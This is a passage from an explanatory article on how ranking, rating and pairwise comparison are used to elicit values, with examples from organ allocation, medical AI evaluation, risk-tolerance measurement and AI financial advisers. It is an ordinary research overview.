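The method assumes that each person's values are linear, meaning that a system's score is a weighted sum of its six results. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights. If someone prefers the second option above, for instance, the program can discard any weights that would score the first option higher. It chooses each new question to rule out as many of the remaining combinations as it can, and a second stage continues until the estimate is close enough. Without an assumption like linearity, the number of questions could grow exponentially with the number of results.

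The 26 people who finished answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. The researchers excluded another 22 people who left early, after 8.3 questions on average. Losing almost half of the participants is a serious weakness, because those who stayed may have had more patience with numbers or stronger views. The participants came from academic communities, and 14 of the 26 had doctorates.

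On average, life years gained per donor heart got the most weight (0.37), followed by survival on the waiting list (0.28), and the distance a heart travels got the least (0.04). Given the ranges used in the study, an extra year of life per heart counted about as much as four percentage points of survival on the waiting list.

To check the weights, the researchers asked each person ten more questions. The weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80% excluding questions that people found too close to call. Also counting wrong predictions as correct when the two scores were within 0.1 of each other raised the figure to 91.2%. For the 13 people who had explained some of their answers, language models given the explanations predicted at most 79.2%, compared with 82.3% for the linear weights. So linear weights are a decent approximation, but they can't represent someone who would reject any system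 that gives disadvantaged patients less than a certain share of transplants.

The researchers then trained an allocation policy to maximise the average person's score and tested it in a simulation based on real records from April to December 2019. The table compares it with current policy, a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years, and the best result possible with knowledge of the future.

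| Result | Current policy | Most years first | Optimized policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival on waiting list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
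| Miles travelled per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Score | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of best score | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The optimized policy reached 0.95 of the best achievable score, compared with 0.66 for current policy. But the simple rule, which needs no survey, reached 0.92. The survey mainly improved fairness. The optimized policy gave transplants to more patients from disadvantaged communities and more patients who are hard to match, with almost no loss of life years.

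The ratios also have the same problem as health values without an anchor, because pairwise choices don't show where zero is. Survival on the waiting list adds about 0.21 to every policy's score because the researchers' scale for it starts at 50%. If the scale started at 80% and each percentage point were worth as much as before, every preference would stay the same, but current policy would get 0.47 of the best score and the optimized policy 0.92. The share of the gap between current policy and perfect foresight that each policy closes is a sounder measure, because moving the zero doesn't affect it. The optimized policy closes 84% of the gap and the simple rule 77%.

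### Choosing between policies for COVID-19

In an earlier experiment, *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) also asked people about whole policies. They used British data from 2020 to simulate 25 ways of deciding which COVID-19 patients should get a critical care bed. Online workers saw the life years each policy would save, its overall survival rate, and the chances of survival and of getting a bed for each of six age groups.

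Each of the 193 participants in the final analysis made 21 comparisons. An algorithm chose ten of the pairs to be as useful as possible, and another ten were random. The program recommended one policy based on each set of ten answers, and the last comparison was between the two recommendations. Of the 155 people who had a preference, 94 chose the policy based on the algorithm's questions and 61 chose the one based on the random questions. Choosing the questions carefully therefore helps, though with only ten answers, people still preferred the policy based on random questions fairly often.

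People's values varied widely, and 128 of the 193 gave a unique series of answers to the selected questions. Some of that variety may come from carelessness. Each comparison involved 28 numbers, but people finished the questionnaire in 6.5 minutes on average, which leaves less than 19 seconds per comparison.

### Choosing between patients

Other studies have had people choose which of two patients should come first. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Borg and colleagues asked 289 online workers to imagine that they had one kidney to give. The workers chose between the patients in all 28 pairs of eight invented patients, who differed in traits such as how much they drank and whether they also had skin cancer. A Bradley-Terry model turned everyone's choices into a single set of scores for matching donors with patients. *Aligning with Heterogeneous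 Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) objects that this approach assumes people broadly share the same values.

Zilberstein and colleagues instead object that such questions confuse means with ends. Someone who gives the kidney to the younger patient every time hasn't said how many extra deaths on the waiting list they would accept in return. The exercise behind the current American system for allocating lungs was even less informative. It asked people whether one attribute, such as blood type, matters more than another, such as distance, if all else is equal, but the answer should depend on how much the distances differ.

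Asking about results seems better for designing a whole system, because people can see what they are giving up. But people can miss problems in tables of percentages that would be obvious in a choice between two patients, such as a rule that passes over the same kind of person every time. It would make sense to set the goals by asking about results, then show people some of the individual decisions those goals lead to.

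### Do people repeat these choices?

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same questions about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, each session had 60 pairs of patients, who differed in the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list, elderly dependents, future working hours and weight. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order. The results cover the 52 of 82 recruits who answered at least half of the questions.

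When almost everyone agreed about who should get the kidney, people gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time. On the three contested pairs, they gave it 86% to 88% of the time. Some people were no more consistent than chance, and only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. Allowing for these differences between people, two answers from the same person to the same contested question would match about 80% of the time. That is higher than the 68% for judgments of chatbot answers in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, though there a switch to a tie also counted as a change.

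Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. They took longer when they went against their usual choice (13.7 seconds versus 9.1 for one of the pairs). They also changed their answers more when their other choices implied that the two patients had similar claims. Thurstone's theory predicts this for close calls.

The researchers then trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs. Models trained on answers from a perfectly consistent rule agreed on 89%, so roughly half of the disagreement between models of the same person came from having too little data, and the rest from people changing or being inconsistent. Models of different people agreed on 73%. Researchers who survey each person only once could therefore mistake a passing mood for a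 lasting difference in values. Individual differences are still worth modelling, since *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) found that models of individuals predicted kidney choices better than models of groups.

### Judging medical AI

Clinicians who evaluate a medical chatbot can compare two answers, rate each one, or check each one against a rubric. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics. A group of 262 physicians wrote the criteria for its 5,000 health conversations, and each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. An AI model checks which criteria an answer meets, adds up the points, and divides by the highest total possible.

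Adding points into one score lets good qualities make up for dangerous ones. Suppose the highest possible total is 40. An answer that earns 34 points for being thorough but loses 8 for recommending an unsafe dose scores 26/40, or 0.65. A plainer answer that earns 24 points and has no unsafe advice scores 0.60. A hospital would want the plainer answer, so it should look at the safety criteria separately from the total.

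Comparisons are even less suitable for checking whether a model meets a safety threshold. Clinicians could prefer model A to model B 70% of the time whether A gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 answers or once in 50. To find that rate, someone has to judge whether each answer would put a patient at risk.

Judging whether a model is safe enough requires a large sample and careful clinicians. Suppose a hospital will accept one dangerous answer in 1,000. Reviewers would need to check about 3,000 answers and find none dangerous to be 95% confident that the true rate is below that limit. If they also wrongly flag 1% of safe answers, they will raise about ten false alarms for every dangerous answer from a model exactly at the limit. An agreement rate of 99% would look excellent in most studies of annotators, but here the results would be almost useless without a second review of every flagged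 answer. Once two models have passed, comparisons are a good way to choose between them.

### Patients, clinicians or the public?

Clinicians should judge whether a dose is safe, because that question has an answer that most patients can't check. But they can't tell from their training how many years of life someone else should give up to avoid pain. One patient might trade three years out of ten and another none, so a doctor or chatbot advising them needs to ask each one rather than rely on a national average.

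For shared budgets, NICE requires values that reflect the general population. The usual argument is that the public pays for the service and anyone might need it. But most people have to imagine the health states they are valuing. In the Barcelona sample, 44% were in full health, and no more than three people reported the worst level in any of the five areas. NICE accepts that the new values could harm some people with chronic and disabling conditions, whose treatments may now look less cost-effective. Asking patients instead wouldn't necessarily help them, because people who have adapted to a disability may give their own health a high value, which would make treatment seem less beneficial.

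Allocating organs affects people who will never meet, so neither doctors nor current patients have an obvious right to decide alone. But the public may apply standards that a health service would reject. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, cite earlier research in which people considered a patient's criminal record and number of dependents relevant to who gets a kidney. A model trained on those judgments would learn to count a criminal record against a patient, and whoever runs the system would have to decide beforehand whether to allow this.

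## How are ranking and rating used for financial decisions?

Someone saving for retirement has to decide how much to put into shares. Over long periods shares have usually earned more than bonds or cash, but they sometimes lose a third of their value or more. The right amount depends partly on how much risk the saver is willing to take, so advisers ask about it using ratings, comparisons and questionnaires that mix the two. These methods often give different answers.

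### Putting a number on caution

The simplest way to measure risk tolerance is a self-rating, such as "How willing are you to take risks, from 0 to 10?" A suitability questionnaire adds up points from the answers to several questions. Researchers also have people choose between gambles, often for real money. IZA World of Labor's *Measuring individual risk preferences* gives the usual argument for real payouts, which is that people should experience the gains and losses that follow from their answers.

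A price list is a series of such choices. Here, each row offers either a sure sum or a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing:

| Sure sum | One person's choice |
|---|---|
| $10 | Gamble |
| $20 | Gamble |
| $30 | Gamble |
| $40 | Sure sum |
| $50 | Sure sum |
| $60 | Sure sum |

This person switches between $30 and $40, so the gamble is worth about $35 to them. It pays $50 on average, so they would give up about $15, or 30%, for certainty. Economists often turn this into a single number, *r*, by assuming that *x* dollars have a value of *x*^(1−*r*). The sure $35 and the gamble are then equally good when

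35^(1−*r*) = 0.5 × 100^(1−*r*)

which gives *r* = 0.34. Someone who ignores risk has an *r* of 0, and more cautious people have higher numbers. The estimate is rough, because switching just one row later would lower it to 0.13.

Another problem is that the *r* from a price list isn't enough to set a portfolio, though it may sort people from bold to cautious. A textbook formula for the fraction of savings to hold in shares divides their expected extra return by *r* times the variance of that return. With an extra return of 5% a year and a standard deviation of 18%, an *r* of 0.34 means this fairly cautious person should borrow heavily and hold shares worth 4.5 times their savings. But if the person thinks of the $35 as an addition to savings of $20,000, the same choice implies an *r* of around 250, and the fraction in shares falls below 1%.

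### How weakly the measures agree

In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of risk-taking, including self-ratings, gambles and similar tasks, and questions about habits such as smoking and drinking. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 people.

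| Average correlation | Self-ratings | Gambles and similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| With others of the same kind (Frey) | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| With others of the same kind (Bagaïni) | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| With risky habits (Frey) | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| With the same measure six months later (Frey) | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Estimated reliability (Bagaïni) | 0.61 | 0.25 |

Self-ratings did better on every row, although only 109 people took the six-month retest. Frey and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.06 between self-ratings and tasks, and Bagaïni and colleagues found correlations of about 0.1 or less between different kinds of measure. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites minimum standards of 0.5 for two measures of the same thing and 0.8 for a retest.

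One explanation is that gamble choices are noisy. Even if two measures capture the same trait, their correlation can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which is 0.39 for reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25. An observed correlation of 0.1 would then imply a true correlation of about 0.26, and the figures from Frey and colleagues imply about 0.11. So noise lowers the observed correlation, but the two kinds of measure would correlate only weakly even without it.

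The other explanation is that self-ratings and gambles measure different things. Frey and colleagues suggest that people rate themselves by remembering risks they have taken in real life, but treat a gamble as a particular puzzle to solve. Their answer would then depend heavily on how the gamble is presented, as it did in the preference reversals between choosing bets and pricing them. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found that people with better numeracy and working memory rated themselves as slightly more willing to take risks. Gamble tasks showed no such link on average, and the results varied widely from task to task.

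Self-ratings could also agree with one another only because people describe themselves in a consistent but mistaken way. Frey and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the agreement. They point to research on impulsivity, a related trait, in which other people's descriptions of someone correlated at about 0.5 with that person's self-reports and only 0.1 with their task results.

There is much less evidence about real investing. The habits in Frey's study were mostly ones such as drinking, smoking and gambling. Bagaïni and colleagues say that some self-ratings predict real behaviour but that few studies have checked. They want self-ratings tested against people's actual share portfolios. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* (2026) warns against relying on one broad question.

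Better gamble tasks might help. *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior* (Schneider and Sutter, 2026) used paid choices to measure prudence and temperance in 658 adolescents, two attitudes to risk that a price list with a single gamble does not measure. Prudence is a particular dislike of risks with a small chance of a very bad result, and temperance is a reluctance to add one risk to another. Both were strongly related to real behaviour, including financial decisions.

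### What advisers have to find out

Under the European Union's investment rules, known as MiFID II, an adviser has to ask about more than attitude to risk. BETTER FINANCE's *Response to ESMA Consultation Paper on Guidelines* quotes the EU's markets regulator on the information that firms need:

- the client's knowledge and experience of investing
- their financial situation, including their ability to bear losses
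- their objectives, including their risk tolerance and how long they want to hold the investment.

A product is suitable only if it fits the client's objectives and risk tolerance and the client could afford the losses, according to Mondaq's *ESMA publishes final guidelines on appropriateness and execution-only requirements under MiFID II*. Frey and colleagues note that financial firms often use self-ratings to meet such requirements. But a self-rating measures only willingness to take risks, so a client who chooses 9 out of 10 could still be unable to pay the rent after a 20% loss.

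Adding up points can hide the fact that a client can't afford to lose money. Suppose a questionnaire gives up to 5 points each for willingness to take risk, experience, years until the client needs the money, and other savings. A willing, experienced investor who needs the money for a house next year and has no other savings might score 5, 5, 1 and 1, for the same total of 12 as someone who scores 3 on everything. A firm should therefore set a limit based on what the client can afford to lose, and use willingness to choose a portfolio within that limit. It also needs accurate answers about debts and savings, which people may be reluctant to give.

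People's attitudes and circumstances change, so one questionnaire isn't enough. *A comparison of risk preference elicitation methods and presentation formats*, a study of a Dutch pension fund for construction workers, says that new legislation requires pension funds and insurers to measure risk attitudes at least every five years. The study compared a traditional questionnaire with a "serious game" and concluded that presentation mattered less than the type of question. A fund that changes its type of question between surveys could therefore mistake the effect of the new questions for a change in its members' attitudes.

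### From answers to a portfolio

Automated advisers, often called robo-advisers, typically turn a client's answers into a risk category and recommend a portfolio for that category. The table shows three model portfolios from the broker Charles Schwab, reproduced in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024). The results are hypothetical and cover 1970 to 2014.

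| | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Bonds | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Cash | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Average yearly return | 8.1% | 9.4% | 10.0% |
| Largest loss | 14.0% | 32.3% | 44.4% |

A small difference in a client's answer can matter a lot near the border between categories. Suppose a robo-adviser recommends the moderate portfolio to people who answer 4 to 6 out of 10 and the aggressive one to people who answer 7 or more. If a client with $50,000 answers 7 instead of 6, the largest past loss for the recommended portfolio rises from about $16,000 to about $22,000. Calibration also matters, because one client's 7 may mean the same as another's 5.

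*FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market* (2026) reports that the order of the possible answers affected how experienced American investors responded to common risk-tolerance questions. In a randomised trial with a leading Chinese robo-adviser, reversing the order put more users into higher risk categories. Those who invested put more into aggressive products, but fewer people invested. A robo-adviser could reduce the problem by asking about risk in several ways and checking with the client when the answers conflict.

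### Agents that take risks for their users

A chatbot that recommends a portfolio leaves the decision to the user, but an AI agent may buy the shares itself. Clatterbuck and colleagues considered three ways for an agent to learn how much risk to take:

- It can imitate the user's past decisions, such as their trades.
- It can follow instructions in plain words, such as "be careful with my savings".
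- It can learn a reward model from the user's choices or ratings, as developers do when they train chatbots.

One reason to avoid building the reward model from imaginary gambles is that the agent could become too bold. In experiments by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people took fewer risks when the money was real, especially when the stakes were high. People who seem more cautious than others in one gamble task can also seem less cautious in another, so raising or lowering everyone's score wouldn't fix the problem.

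Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer self-ratings and real behaviour. They cite a German survey of about 22,000 people in which a simple question about willingness to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of people's general attitude to risk. They suggest using a question answered on a scale from 0 to 10 to sort users into five broad classes, each with preset agent behaviour. The agent could then adjust as it learns more, for example by asking the user which of two past trades was better.

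This is a sensible starting point, and the later review by Bagaïni and colleagues supports the view that self-ratings are more repeatable. But a general question about risk is a poor guide to how much risk people will take with their savings. In the German data, people's willingness to take risks in one area of life correlated at only about 0.5 with their willingness in another, so someone who takes risks in sport may avoid them when investing. A financial agent should at least ask about financial risk specifically.

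Real behaviour can also mislead an agent. If someone sold all their shares during a crash and regretted it, an agent that imitates them will sell in the next crash. A trading record doesn't show which alternatives the person noticed, either. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that users may want an agent to do better than they did themselves, in which case it should give more weight to what they say they want than to what they have done.

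### GUIDE: a conversation with a statistical model behind it

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) combines several kinds of question in one system. A language model talks to the user, while a separate statistical model estimates what the user wants. GUIDE can ask the user to choose between two portfolios or to compare priorities, such as whether low fees matter more than low risk. It can also ask about firm rules and learn from anything the user writes.

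The statistical model holds 200 guesses about how much weight the user gives to each quality of a portfolio. Suppose one guess gives safety 80% of the weight and growth 20%, and another reverses these weights. A cautious portfolio scores 0.9 for safety and 0.3 for growth, and a bold one scores 0.3 and 0.9. Under the first guess, the portfolios are worth 0.78 and 0.42 to the user. GUIDE puts twice the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula, which predicts that the user will choose the cautious portfolio 67% of the time. Under the second guess, the formula predicts 33%. If the user chooses the cautious portfolio, the first guess becomes about twice as likely relative to the second.

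GUIDE generally selects the question expected to most reduce uncertainty about the order of the portfolios. It starts with information from a national survey of American investors, so not everything has to be learned from the user. Firm rules remove portfolios completely, so they handle losses the user can't afford better than a weight, which high returns could outweigh.

Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five simulated investors with a choice of 75 portfolios, running 50 trials for each investor. They measured regret, the difference in value between the investor's best portfolio and the recommended one. GUIDE's average regret was 0.278 after one question and 0.038 after five. Two earlier methods, OPEN and PEBOL, started at 0.678 and 0.651, and their regret after five questions was still more than ten times GUIDE's.

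The mix of question types doesn't explain GUIDE's better start. A version that worked out which qualities mattered to the investor and then used only pairwise comparisons began with a regret of 0.279, almost the same as the full system's. The full system did as well or better for the first five questions, but the pairwise version ended with lower regret for two of the investors. Mixing question types seems most useful when the user will answer only a few questions.

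The comparison with earlier methods is also uneven, because GUIDE used Claude Opus 4.7 while OPEN and PEBOL used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Language models working alone came closer to GUIDE for some investors. The simulated investors valued portfolios by adding up weighted qualities, as GUIDE assumes, but real people's preferences may not be so simple. No published test has yet had real people use GUIDE.

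### The same advice in three styles

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, collected ratings and rankings of financial advice from 285 American adults. They wrote advice for eight situations, such as whether to pay off a credit card before buying a laptop. They wrote each piece of advice in the neutral style of an AI assistant, the measured style of a financial planner, and the chatty style of an online forum, keeping the recommendation, figures and main reasoning the same.

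Participants first rated four pieces of advice, one at a time, on ten seven-point scales. They then saw the expert, forum and AI styles side by side for a new situation and ranked them. The expert style came first for 47.4% of people, the forum style for 29.1% and the AI style for 23.5%. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. Some participants saw labels saying who had supposedly written the advice, but the order was the same among those who saw no labels.

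The ratings also favoured the expert style, though less clearly. It scored about 0.2 standard deviations above the AI style for overall quality, trust and willingness to follow the advice. If ratings follow a bell curve and the other two styles have the same average, a lead of that size would put the expert style first about 39% of the time, compared with 47.4% in the ranking. Seeing the answers together may have made the differences easier to notice, but the gap between the two percentages is small and could be partly chance, and people ranked a different situation from the ones they had rated.

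The ratings were more useful for explaining the result. They showed that people trusted the AI and forum styles about equally but for different reasons, which a ranking alone would have hidden. People found the forum style clearer and less likely to cause harm, while the AI style seemed to come from a more knowledgeable source and to be more open about risks.

### Does liking advice show that it is good?

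The study by Kapadia and colleagues is a good test of this because all three styles recommended the same thing, so anyone who followed the advice would have ended up with the same money. Yet the expert style was ranked first twice as often as the AI style. A reward model trained on these rankings would learn to favor responses that sound like a financial planner without learning to favor better advice. Clearer writing may still help people understand their options, but the study measured only whether they felt comfortable following the advice, not what they did or what happened to their savings.

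Waiting for the results wouldn't solve the problem quickly. Suppose one chatbot's portfolios earn one percentage point a year more than another's on average, and the yearly gap between them has a standard deviation of five points. It would take about 100 years of returns to be reasonably sure which was better. Adding more clients would hardly help, because they would all be investing in the same markets. Judging by early results can even reward bad advice, since a reckless portfolio usually earns high returns while prices are rising.

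Experts can check some parts of financial advice immediately. If $10,000 grows at 6% a year for 30 years, it becomes about $57,400. A yearly fee that cuts growth to 5% leaves about $43,200. An expert can see that cost right away. They can also check whether the client has expensive debts to pay off first, or would have to sell investments after a market fall to pay the rent. Developers should have experts check these points separately, even when clients like the answer. Clients are better judges of whether they would accept a worse year in exchange for a better chance of retiring early.
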